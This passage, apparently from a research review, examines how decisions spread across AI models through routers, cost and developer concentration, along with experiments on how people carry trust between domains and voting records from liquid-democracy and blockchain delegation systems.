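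Trust by domain gave the right answer to 80.9 per cent of the questions, at a cost of $69 per 1,000. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 cost the same and was about one percentage point more accurate, which is within the margin of error. The paper's figures imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash alone would have been right about 81 per cent of the time, for roughly $6 per 1,000 questions. Trust by domain therefore spread the decisions among models, but was no more accurate than giving them all to one inexpensive model.

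Another commercial router, Orca, spread the questions over 96 models without regard to competence. The model it chose had almost no relation to the question's source, and Orca was 10.5 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random between two good models.

OpenRouter's router bases its choices on the models that OpenRouter's customers called most often for similar tasks in the previous seven days, so those choices indirectly show what people use for different tasks. The platform offers 415 models, but in each of six settings the router used only six to ten of them for the 800 questions. Knowing a question's source removed about 50 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty about which model the router would pick. Popularity therefore varied by task, but within a small group of models. The paper does not establish whether the router's own calls count towards popularity. If they do, a model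 that becomes popular early could stay popular partly because the router keeps choosing it.

### Why cost spreads decisions

Even if one model is best at everything, an institution may have reason to use others because of price. In the 2026 pool, Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Claude Opus 5 and cost 96 per cent less. Wang and colleagues calculated how well a router could do if it were given the exact difficulty of every question. With two models to choose from, it was never more than one percentage point below the best result from a larger selection. Most commercial routers offer many more than two models, and the extra ones mainly increase the chance of a bad choice.

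The budget then determines the shares. By the paper's figures, Claude Opus 5 costs about $140 per 1,000 questions. An institution with $20 to spend per 1,000 questions could send Opus about one in ten, for an effective number of 1.2. With $40, it could send about a quarter, for an effective number of 1.6. The institution would need about $73 for an equal split.

This is a division of labour by difficulty, and it can run through every subject. It also has an odd shape. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 2 and a weak one an ability of 0. The Rasch model gives these chances of success:

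| Difficulty of the question | Strong model | Weak model | Gain from using the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

A router designed to get the most correct answers for a given budget should send moderately difficult questions to the strong, expensive model and the hardest ones to the weak model, since both will probably fail on those. Wang and colleagues argue that users would still want the strong model to attempt the hardest questions, though they say this is a judgement readers may reject. Under either policy, the strong model might answer only a tenth of all questions but most of those where the choice of model matters.

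Spending can be far more concentrated than decisions. In the table that Lee adopted, one of the 21 entries, Korean coding questions answered by Claude Fable 5, accounted for 88 per cent of the spending. The effective number falls from 4.6 when measured by decisions to about 1.3 when measured by spending.

### Where specialisation is stronger

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they repeated their analysis on an older and more varied pool of models. They used SPROUT, a published collection of answers from 13 models to 44,241 queries. Giving each source of questions to its own model worked better than routing by difficulty, which suggests that those models did have distinct strengths. They also note that specialisation might matter more among the strongest models, where general ability is nearly equal, and cite the technical report on Sakana Fugu, a commercial system that routes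 among such models. Outsiders can't see which model Fugu's router picks, so they can't calculate decision shares from its use.

Dividing work among models may also help more on long tasks than on single questions. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a router to choose among six models at every step of a task. In a simulated science laboratory, the router scored 53.8, compared with 48.4 for GPT-5 alone, and cost 59 per cent less. On difficult academic questions with access to search and programming tools, it was right 26.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5 25.1 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

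On the academic questions, the router used DeepSeek-V3.2 for web searches 1.7 times as often as that model's overall share would predict, Kimi-K2 for reading web pages twice as often, and GPT-5 for running code 1.5 times as often. These ratios show which models the router learned to choose for each step, but no separate test showed that those models were better at it. The six models differ greatly in price and the router worked under a budget, so it may partly have learned where a cheaper model was good enough.

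In the laboratory tasks, GPT-5 took 50.8 per cent of the early steps. The effective number of models for those steps was between 2.0 and 3.3, depending on how the other five models split the rest. An older router in the same comparison gave DeepSeek and Gemini models about 45 per cent of the steps each, for an effective number of about 2.4.

Developers can also produce specialists on purpose. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *IR3DE*, trained copies of one small language model on different kinds of text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On legal text, the copy trained on mathematics had about 2.4 times the perplexity of the copy trained on law, a much larger gap than most between general-purpose models. But in another set, the copies trained on history and philosophy had perplexities within 2 per cent of each other on both subjects, so training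 on different subjects does not always produce different skills. The weak specialisation of 2026 models therefore reflects how developers train them, and it could change if developers began to sell models for particular fields.

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts networks, in which a small component sends each word or piece of a word to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Training determines how the blocks divide the work, and the design does not require them to divide it by subject, such as law or medicine. An institution that consults the model is consulting one advisor, not a separate advisor for each block.

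### Counting firms instead of models

Decisions spread over several models can still depend on a few companies. In Lee's table, the seven models come from five developers. DeepSeek accounts for a third of the decisions, Google 29 per cent, OpenAI 19 per cent, and xAI and Anthropic 10 per cent each. Counting by developer instead of by model lowers the effective number only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.0.

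The small models that Li and colleagues tested show a larger drop. If each test set is assigned to its leading model, the effective number is 6.1 counted by model and 4.7 counted by developer. One of the most frequent leaders is a DeepSeek model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, as its full name indicates, and counting it with the Qwen family lowers the number to 2.7. Counting by developer is useful for knowing who can change or withdraw a model, while counting by shared base is more useful for judging whether two models inherit the same faults.

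The leading AI models change faster than the firms that make them. Wang and colleagues studied 26 models, 20 chosen in early June 2026 and six added in mid-August. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in the June group, with 57. By August, three newer models in the study had passed it. Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. An institution that always used the top-scoring model would have switched models within about ten weeks but could have stayed with Anthropic. Two snapshots are too few to establish how often the lead passes from one developer to another.

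However, eight developers had a model that scored between 56 and 62, if models chosen by the commercial routers are included. With competitors this close, an institution can deliberately spread its decisions among them without losing much accuracy. In Lee's test, the seven best models answered between 236 and 245 questions correctly. Rotating among them equally would give an effective number of 7, more than the table by task type achieved. It would average about 240 correct answers, 1.6 percentage points less than always using Claude Opus 5. Rotation spreads decisions even when models' relative performance is the same in every domain, but it doesn't use differences between domains to improve accuracy.

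### Errors that models share

A vote among several models would also spread influence within each question. But under the Rasch model, their errors are not independent, because a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them.

In the jury example, three judges were each right 70 per cent of the time, and their majority was right 78 per cent of the time. If three models instead each have a 95 per cent chance of being right on easy questions and a 45 per cent chance on hard ones, and half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. But the majority is right on 99 per cent of the easy questions and only 43 per cent of the hard ones, for an average of 71 per cent. Voting therefore adds about one percentage point instead of eight, even though no model copies another.

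Lee's results give direct evidence that the models share failures. On 20 of the 294 questions, none of the 14 models was right in both runs, and in the first run all of them failed on 14 questions. If the models' errors were independent and each model was right only half the time, all 14 would miss the same question about once in 16,000 questions. Some of these questions may have had faulty translations or answer keys, but models from seven developers failed on them, so choosing a different developer would not have helped.

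These counts record only whether an answer was right, so they can't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer. When models fail in different ways, the user can see from their disagreement that the question is hard. But if five models from five firms all give the same wrong answer, an institution that treats agreement as a sign of reliability has no reason to check it.

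## Experiments on whether people keep trust within a domain

Trusting advisors by domain requires a separate record of each advisor's accuracy in each domain, which people may not keep. Suppose an AI model is right on 95 per cent of medical questions and 75 per cent of legal ones, while a lawyer is right on 70 per cent of medical questions and 80 per cent of legal ones. A manager who keeps the records separate asks the model about medicine and the lawyer about law. But if the manager's impression of each advisor's legal skill is 70 per cent legal record and 30 per cent medical record, the model scores 81 on law and the lawyer 77. The manager then asks the model about both domains, and the effective number of advisors falls from 2 to 1. Psychologists have tested whether people carry trust from one domain to another in this way, first with human advisors and more recently with AI systems.

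### Political agreement and an unrelated task

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether people consult those who share their politics on a question unrelated to politics. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps". The researchers had chosen at random which shapes counted as blaps, so participants could not learn the answer from the shapes and benefited from finding out who else was good at the task.

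In the learning stage, participants alternated between classifying shapes and saying whether they agreed with political statements. After each response they saw the answer of one of four "sources", supposedly earlier participants but in fact algorithms. For shape questions, they also learned whether the source was right. They saw each source answer 20 shape questions and 20 political ones.

Two of the sources agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements, and two on 20 per cent. Within each pair, one source was right on 80 per cent of the shapes and the other on 50 per cent, so political agreement with the participant did not predict accuracy on the shapes. All four sources also gave the same answer as the participant on about half of the shapes. This matters because, in earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite, people gave others a lot of credit for correct judgements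 they agreed with but almost none for those they disagreed with.

In the choice stage, participants classified 120 new shapes. For each one, they gave an answer, picked one of two sources to consult, and could then change their answer. They received no more feedback. The table gives the results of the original experiment, with 97 participants, followed by the researchers' own replication, with 101.

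| Source | Competence rating, out of 100 | Share of choices | Participants switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Five of the six possible pairs included at least one accurate source. Someone who chose only by accuracy would have consulted an accurate source 83 per cent of the time, and someone who chose at random, 50 per cent. The participants did so 57 and 56 per cent of the time. The advice they consulted was therefore right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for choosing only by accuracy and 65 per cent for choosing at random.

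Likeness had a larger effect on choices than accuracy did. Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.26 for likeness and 0.20 for accuracy in the first experiment, and 0.20 and 0.12 in the second. The evidence is weaker for the most striking result, that participants preferred the like-minded source that guessed to the opposed source that was usually right. This preference was statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.038) but not in the replication (p = 0.11), although the difference was in the same direction and participants again rated the guesser as more competent.

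The incentives were modest: participants received $2.50 and expected a performance bonus of $2.50 to $7.50, though everyone who finished got $5. The selection of participants is a bigger concern. Before the choice stage, the researchers asked participants 12 times which of two sources was more similar to them, and dropped anyone who made more than one mistake. This removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. There was no such test for accuracy, so those who remained had noticed which source was more similar to them, but not necessarily which was more accurate. The questions may also have kept similarity in their minds.

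Survey answers suggest that people try to keep politics out of unrelated subjects. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* reports a survey of 208 people, who gave an expert's political preferences more importance on topics they considered more politicized. But they also rated general qualities such as intelligence and moral character above a relevant degree or years of education. Someone who judges expertise by general qualities has little reason to track an advisor's record separately in each domain.

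### One AI system, several tasks

A general-purpose AI system is a harder case than a human advisor with a known profession, because the same interface answers every kind of question. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 American adults an AI assistant whose answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent when planning a day trip and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind, with the tasks in random order, for £2.25 plus up to £3 for performance. On each question they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right.

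Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues read this as trust carried from task to task. But people who are more optimistic about AI would give higher estimates in every task even if they carried nothing over. When the researchers compared each participant's estimates with that participant's own average, the 3-point difference fell to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This comparison probably understates the carryover, because participants who began the second task unusually hopeful also tended to end it hopeful, which pushes the figure down.

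The effect of the AI's actual accuracy is better evidence, because the order of the tasks was random. Starting estimates in the second task were about 5 points higher when the AI had been 90 per cent accurate in the first task than when it had been 30 per cent accurate. They were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The AI's accuracy was always low in the grammar task and high in the picture task, so part of the 5-point difference could come from the tasks themselves.

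This probably had little effect on how much participants relied on the AI. In this experiment, a 10-point higher estimate went with about 20 per cent higher odds of letting the AI answer. On that basis, a 5-point higher estimate would raise a 50 per cent chance of delegating to about 52 per cent. However, after each outcome participants corrected their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given how much they had said a right or wrong answer would change their minds.

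A smaller experiment found a much larger difference. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked 32 bilingual writers to produce one advertisement in English and one in Spanish for the World Wildlife Fund. They could use an AI assistant that performed better in English on two of three benchmarks. The writers earned £5 and could win up to £10 more if their advertisements were among the most persuasive. Those who began in English used the assistant's drafting feature 28 times for the English text, compared with ten times for those who had already written in Spanish (p = 0.04). The researchers concluded that a weaker experience in Spanish had put writers off the assistant in English.

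The 16 writers who began in English used the feature more in both languages than those who began in Spanish. Carry-over would produce this pattern, but so would a few enthusiastic users who happened to be in the same group. The experiment had no measure of the writers' habits before the first task that could distinguish these explanations. The difference in use also had no visible effect on the result, since 720 people who read the advertisements or a control text gave similar amounts whichever order the writers had followed.

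Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another, by Manoli and colleagues, participants who saw one AI system behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they did with humans. If an institution's staff react this way, every model could lose its share of decisions after one fails, including models with good records in their own domains.

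### When carrying trust over is reasonable

The 2026 experiment treats a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. This is too strict if competence is partly general, as it is in current AI models. Someone who has seen one model do well in medicine and another do badly should expect the first to do better in law, even without having tried either there. If accuracy varies equally across models in both domains and the correlation between domains is 0.3, the best forecast for law carries over 3 points of every 10-point difference in medicine. Carrying over that much would be an error if the correlation were zero.

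The reasonable amount also shrinks as the record in the second domain grows. The shape experiment is therefore more informative than the others, because participants had a record for the task itself. Suppose a participant expects like-minded people to be ten percentage points better at shapes, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it came from n observed answers. The like-minded guesser got 10 of 20 shapes right and the accurate opponent got 16. The participant should still favour the like-minded guesser only if 0.1 × n exceeds 6, so n would have to be above 60, three times the number of answers seen from each source. A rational participant could hardly be that sure that politics predicts skill with shapes. Imperfect memory makes the behaviour somewhat more defensible, since participants saw no running totals and had to keep track of four sources at once.

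People also seem to overestimate how general an AI system's competence is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people judging where else a language model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. People generalized in consistent ways, but the models did not always follow those patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes the same research as finding that people predict well from one task to another when the performer is human, and poorly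 when it is a language model. People may therefore have learned a sensible habit from judging other people and now apply it to systems with a different pattern of strengths.

Some spillover does not fit the idea that people are inferring an advisor's general competence. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants played a farmer predicting how much water two fictional crops needed. They had a simple rule for the easy crop but had to learn the hard one from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system. When the system made systematic errors on the hard crop, participants delegated less on the easy one, although its predictions there were as good as possible. But when it erred on the easy crop, they could become more willing to delegate on the hard one. If participants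 had been estimating general competence, errors on either crop should have lowered their trust on the other. The increase looks more like a contrast effect, in which the AI's good performance stands out beside its bad performance.

An experimenter could separate inference from bias by varying how closely accuracy in one domain predicts accuracy in another. One group would first meet AI systems that are each good or bad at everything, and a second group would meet systems whose accuracy in one domain is unrelated to their accuracy in others. If participants draw reasonable inferences, the first group should carry more trust into a new domain than the second, and this carry-over should fade in both groups as they see more results there. A general halo would produce similar carry-over in both groups. The 2025 and 2026 experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because each participant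 met only one AI system and so could not learn whether systems that are good in one domain are usually good in others.

### Showing accuracy by domain

Showing people each advisor's record in the domain at hand might not stop trust from spilling over between domains. Biswas and colleagues point out in their study of writers that participants in the crop experiment saw separate graphs of the AI's errors for the two crops, and trust still spilled over. But the experiment varied the AI's errors, not the display, so we can't tell from it whether the spillover would have been worse without the graphs.

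The shape experiment suggests that displaying accurate figures on competence might stop people from being swayed by like-minded guessers, yet leave much of their preference for consulting them. Marks and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the effect of likeness came from mistaken ratings of competence. The ratings accounted for the whole effect on influence, meaning how often participants switched to a source's answer. But about 60 per cent of the effect on whom participants chose to consult remained in both experiments after the model allowed for the ratings. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the ratings but did not change them. If the ratings were a noisy measure of what participants believed, the model would understate how much a correction could achieve.

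In their 2026 paper, Biswas and colleagues recommend showing users how reliable an AI system is in each domain, for example by counting how many of its answers in the current session proved correct. They did not test such displays, and none of these experiments compared people who saw one with people who did not. Short records could also mislead users. An AI system that is right 60 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting either at most four or at least eight of ten answers right, so a user who saw only that count could easily mistake an average system for a poor or an excellent one.

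An algorithm that keeps a separate weight for each advisor in each context avoids the problem of memory and has no political preferences. Spillover can still occur if people are allowed to override the algorithm's choices or decide which advisors to admit.

### When outcomes come late or never

All these experiments were short, and most gave quick, unambiguous feedback. Participants in the 2026 study learned the truth within moments of every answer, and the shape experiment gave 20 results per source in one session. But a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a company that rejects a plan may never learn how it would have gone. With so little evidence from the domain, people have to rely more on what they know from elsewhere. That makes spillover more reasonable, but mistaken spillover also lasts longer.

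People who use an AI system every day for years may learn where it fails, which they could not learn from ten questions per task. Professionals also have more at stake than participants who risk only a bonus of a few pounds. The gaps between the scripted accuracies of 30, 60 and 90 per cent should also be easier to notice than those between leading AI models, so people might find it harder to keep accurate separate records in practice.

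Without immediate feedback, real users also have more trouble checking an advisor's answers in subjects they don't know well. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which participants classified familiar and unfamiliar things with an AI system's help. How much they trusted the system on the unfamiliar things depended on how well it did on the familiar ones. A lawyer who asks an AI model about a medical matter is in the same position, because the lawyer needs medical advice but is better able to judge the model's legal advice.

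## Records of voting systems that let people delegate by topic

Some political parties, companies and online organisations let members delegate their votes to people they trust, in some cases separately for each subject. This arrangement, called liquid democracy, is the closest thing in regular use to trusting human advisors by domain. Its voting records cover years, whereas most experiments last a single session.

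### How delegation works

In a liquid democracy, each member can vote on a question or delegate that vote to another member, and can take it back later. Delegations chain, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, C casts all three votes. In LiquidFeedback, the software that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, a member can name a delegate for everything, for one area such as environmental policy, or for a single issue. The Register's *Google bods reform DEMOCRACY in coconut or vitamin water quandry* (2015) describes a system inside Google where employees could delegate their votes on cafeteria food and still cast their own votes on IT hardware.

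*Liquid Democracy in Practice* (Revel, Halpern and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the count with seven voters. A delegates to B, who delegates to D, and D also ends up with G's vote. C delegates to F, and E votes alone. D then has a weight of 4, F has 2 and E has 1. Because D holds a majority, D decides every yes-or-no question alone, and the true effective number is 1. Treating the weights as decision shares would give 2.3.

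Many studies report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same weight and close to 1 if one person in a large group has all the weight. It depends heavily on how many members have no weight. If ten delegates share all the votes equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.99 in a group of 1,000 and 0.999 in a group of 10,000, although the effective number is 10 in both.

### The Pirate Party's super-voters

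*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the Pirate Party's online voting platform from August 2010 to November 2013. Its 13,836 users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals in 22 areas and made 14,964 delegations. Voting weights on each issue roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so a weight ten times as large was about 24 times as rare. Only 38 voters ever had more than 100 delegations, but the Gini coefficient of delegations received rose over the period. One delegate, a linguistics professor, received so many that Der Spiegel wrote that his "vote was like a decree" (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*).

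Kling and colleagues distinguish between potential and exercised power. A voter has potential power if switching sides would change the result, and exercises power if the result would have been different without that voter's ballots. Suppose a proposal passes by 60 votes to 50, and one delegate cast 8 of the 60 votes. If the delegate had switched sides, the proposal would have failed by 58 to 52. Without those 8 votes, it would still have passed by 52 to 50, so the delegate had potential power but did not exercise it.

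Potential power grew roughly in proportion to a voter's weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful voters reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. Voters with many delegations, called "super-voters", sided with the majority more often than ordinary users did. Kling and colleagues suggest that public ballots and the risk of losing delegations restrained the super-voters. Without any delegations, 84.9 per cent of the results would have been the same.

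That last figure shows what would have happened if everyone who delegated had stayed away. The result might have been different if they had voted themselves. The concentration of power is also still a concern despite the super-voters' restraint. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) points out that a balanced distribution of power could still be desirable, and Kling and colleagues see no reason to assume the restraint would last.

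Kling and colleagues added the three levels of delegation together, so we can't tell from their figures whether delegations by area were more dispersed than delegations for everything, or whether the same people led in most of the 22 areas.

The proportion of mutual delegations may indirectly show whether members trusted different people in different domains. The software does not allow delegations within an area to form a loop, so two members can delegate to each other only in different areas or on different issues. Trust by domain should produce such pairs when people have different strengths. The proportion fell over the period, as more delegations went to super-voters who did not delegate back. However, a rise in delegations that cover everything could have caused this fall even if area delegations had not changed.

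### A network with separate delegates for each topic

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that hosts software on independently owned machines, keeps delegations separate by topic. People gain voting power by locking the network's tokens in accounts called neurons. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) explains that a neuron can follow a group of other neurons on each topic. It votes automatically if a majority of the group agrees, and otherwise abstains. *The Economics of Blockchain Governance* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) reports that the network rewards delegated votes as well as direct ones. Token holders therefore gain by following someone even on topics they know nothing about.

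In *Graph of follower relationships for known neurons*, a forum discussion started by a user called Chad, staff explain that neurons at first had a default setting for whom to follow on every topic. Many therefore followed the DFINITY Foundation, which develops the network. The default was later cancelled for a few topics, including governance, which covers general motions about the network's future. This resembled an experiment, because the same people had to choose a delegate on some topics but could keep the default on others.

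The table shows DFINITY's share of the votes cast, including its followers' votes. The figures are a participant's unofficial calculations in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*, a forum discussion from early 2025. A new rule had just begun to reduce the voting power of neurons whose owners did not confirm whom they followed.

| Topic | Before the new rule | After it began |
|---|---|---|
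| Motions (default cancelled earlier) | 34.1% | 38.7% |
| Administration of the machines | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| Management of application software | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| Deployment of system versions | 94.5% | 97.1% |

On the last three topics, DFINITY had more than half of the votes cast, so it could decide any ordinary proposal. The effective number was therefore 1 within each topic and across all three, even though holders could choose a different delegate for each. On motions, the other voters could outvote DFINITY.

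Inactivity explains part of this difference. Another person in the same discussion recalled that participation in governance votes was only about 40 per cent shortly after the network cancelled the default, and later rose to about 60 per cent. Many neurons had therefore been voting through a default that their owners never chose. In a 2022 discussion of the DFINITY Foundation's voting policy, a forum member estimated that followers on governance added only about 3 percentage points to the foundation's own 22 per cent of all voting power.

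But other factors complicate this comparison. DFINITY mostly abstained on motions until early 2022, so anyone who wanted voting rewards had a reason to follow someone else on that topic. DFINITY also develops the software that the technical proposals concern, so an informed holder might choose to follow it on those.

The new rule provides some evidence that many people did want to follow DFINITY. If its votes on technical topics had come mainly from abandoned accounts, its share should have fallen sharply as those accounts lost power, but it stayed above 80 per cent. This evidence is limited because the participant who made the calculations expected about twice as much voting power to disappear in the end, and because confirming an old choice is probably easier than making a new one.

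Outsiders can't fully measure the concentration, because the network does not publish each neuron's followers. Schmid and Shestakov (2024), in *Blockchain Governance and Liquid Democracy*, counted only the voting power that neurons held themselves. The Gini coefficient was 0.844, and the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of neurons needed to reach 51 per cent of voting power, was 247. They could see only 18,259 of about 152,000 neurons. One organisation can also control many neurons, and DFINITY alone listed 56 that it would use for governance votes.

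Smaller organisations that run on the network do publish whom each neuron follows, so researchers could compare concentration by topic there. Okutan and colleagues, one of whom works at DFINITY, studied participation, approval and speed in 14 of them. On average, 64 per cent of voting power took part and 97 per cent of that approved the proposal. The researchers note that such high approval could reflect either agreement or dominance by a few neurons. Participation was usually lower on critical proposals, such as transfers from the treasury, probably because setting up following for them took more effort, which many holders did not make.

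### Delegating everything at once

Other blockchain organisations have delegates who vote on all proposals. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that the top ten delegates on the Cardano network hold 48.7 per cent of active voting power, the top 20 hold 63.6 per cent and the top 50 hold 84.8 per cent. These figures imply that the effective number of delegates is at most about 36. In Gitcoin, which funds public goods, Schmid and Shestakov found that the top ten delegates held 47.9 per cent of all delegates' voting power, which implies an effective number of at most about 30.

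*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the largest voter at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, cast 46 per cent of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022. With one share that large, the effective number of voters cannot exceed 4.7. Concentration, measured by the sum of the squared shares (the Herfindahl index), fell gradually over the period. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients of voting power above 0.94 for every organisation it compared, and 0.99 for Uniswap and two others.

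Voting on the Internet Computer's technical topics is more concentrated than in any of these, so letting people delegate by topic does not by itself disperse votes. The comparison can't show whether topic delegation helps or harms, because the organisations also differ in how their tokens are distributed. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) divides delegates into those who receive more than half of their tokens from one holder and those who represent a wider community. In many of the systems it examined, almost all voting power belonged to the first group, which includes large holders who delegate to themselves, so this concentration reflects wealth more than trust.

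### Whether delegates are more often right

Revel and colleagues tested delegation on questions with known answers. Participants, in groups of 11 to 32 people with some social ties, answered 25 questions in five domains: landmarks, film music, the meaning of English idioms, predicting sports results, and following a ball hidden under cups. After reading a description of each domain, they either answered its questions or named a delegate. At the end they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare each group's accuracy with and without delegation.

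The larger version of the study, by Berinsky and colleagues, had 168 participants and more than 11,000 votes. Less competent participants were more likely to delegate, and more competent ones were more likely to receive delegations. Overall, groups were more likely to reach the right answer with delegation than with direct voting. This suggests that people can find competent advisors in each domain, at least among people they know. But no group had to choose one delegate for all five domains, so the experiments don't show how much it helped to choose a delegate separately for each one.

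Too much delegation can cancel this gain. If 101 people are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to one person who is right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation does no lasting harm in large groups if the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows and delegation raises average competence by at least a fixed amount. Both conditions hold even in a model where delegates attract new votes in proportion to those they already have, as long as everyone delegates only to more competent people and has some fixed chance of voting directly.

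*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) reports less favourable results from two experiments. Although the experts were better informed, delegation appeared to do worse than both majority voting by everyone and letting people abstain. In the experiment with a precise theoretical prediction, participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Delegating gives extra weight to one person, unlike abstaining, which leaves the decision to everyone who still votes. The two research groups' results are compatible because the benefit of delegation depends on how much better the delegates are and how many votes they collect.

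### Earned trust or visibility

Some of the Pirate Party records fit the view that delegates earned their influence. Users who received delegations had voted on a median of 64 issues, compared with 42 for users who delegated and 8 for all voters. Before one user delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61 per cent of proposals, compared with 51 per cent for random pairs. Kling and colleagues conclude that shared political views were not the main reason for delegating, so members may have chosen delegates for their competence. Members could also inspect their delegates' votes and withdraw support.

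The same facts fit the view that members chose whoever was visible, since active members are easier to notice. *Fairness in Token Delegation* describes a "rich-get-richer" process that favours highly visible delegates. But a skewed distribution of votes can't prove that visibility was the cause, because good delegates would also attract many votes. Members who trusted someone on one subject could also have come to trust them on another, as in the experiments on advice.

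Separating these explanations requires knowing how much existing delegations attract new ones when the delegates are equally good. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), a simulation study, represents this effect by an exponent h. If h is 1, a delegate with 100 delegations attracts new ones ten times as fast as a delegate with 10, and if h is 0, popularity has no effect. According to the study, nobody has measured h in delegation networks. A platform could estimate it by hiding delegation counts from a random half of its members. It could also measure inertia by cancelling the delegations of another random group and counting how many people choose the same delegate again.

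Even then, researchers could not calculate regret for most of these votes, because regret requires a loss for each answer and a vote on copyright policy has no correct answer to score it against. Agreement with the majority can't replace a correct answer, since a delegate who often votes with the majority may be competent, cautious or merely conventional. The voters also chose to join a party or buy a token, and some later stopped taking part. Many Pirate Party users became inactive during the debate over super-voters, so the later records may contain few votes from the people who objected most.
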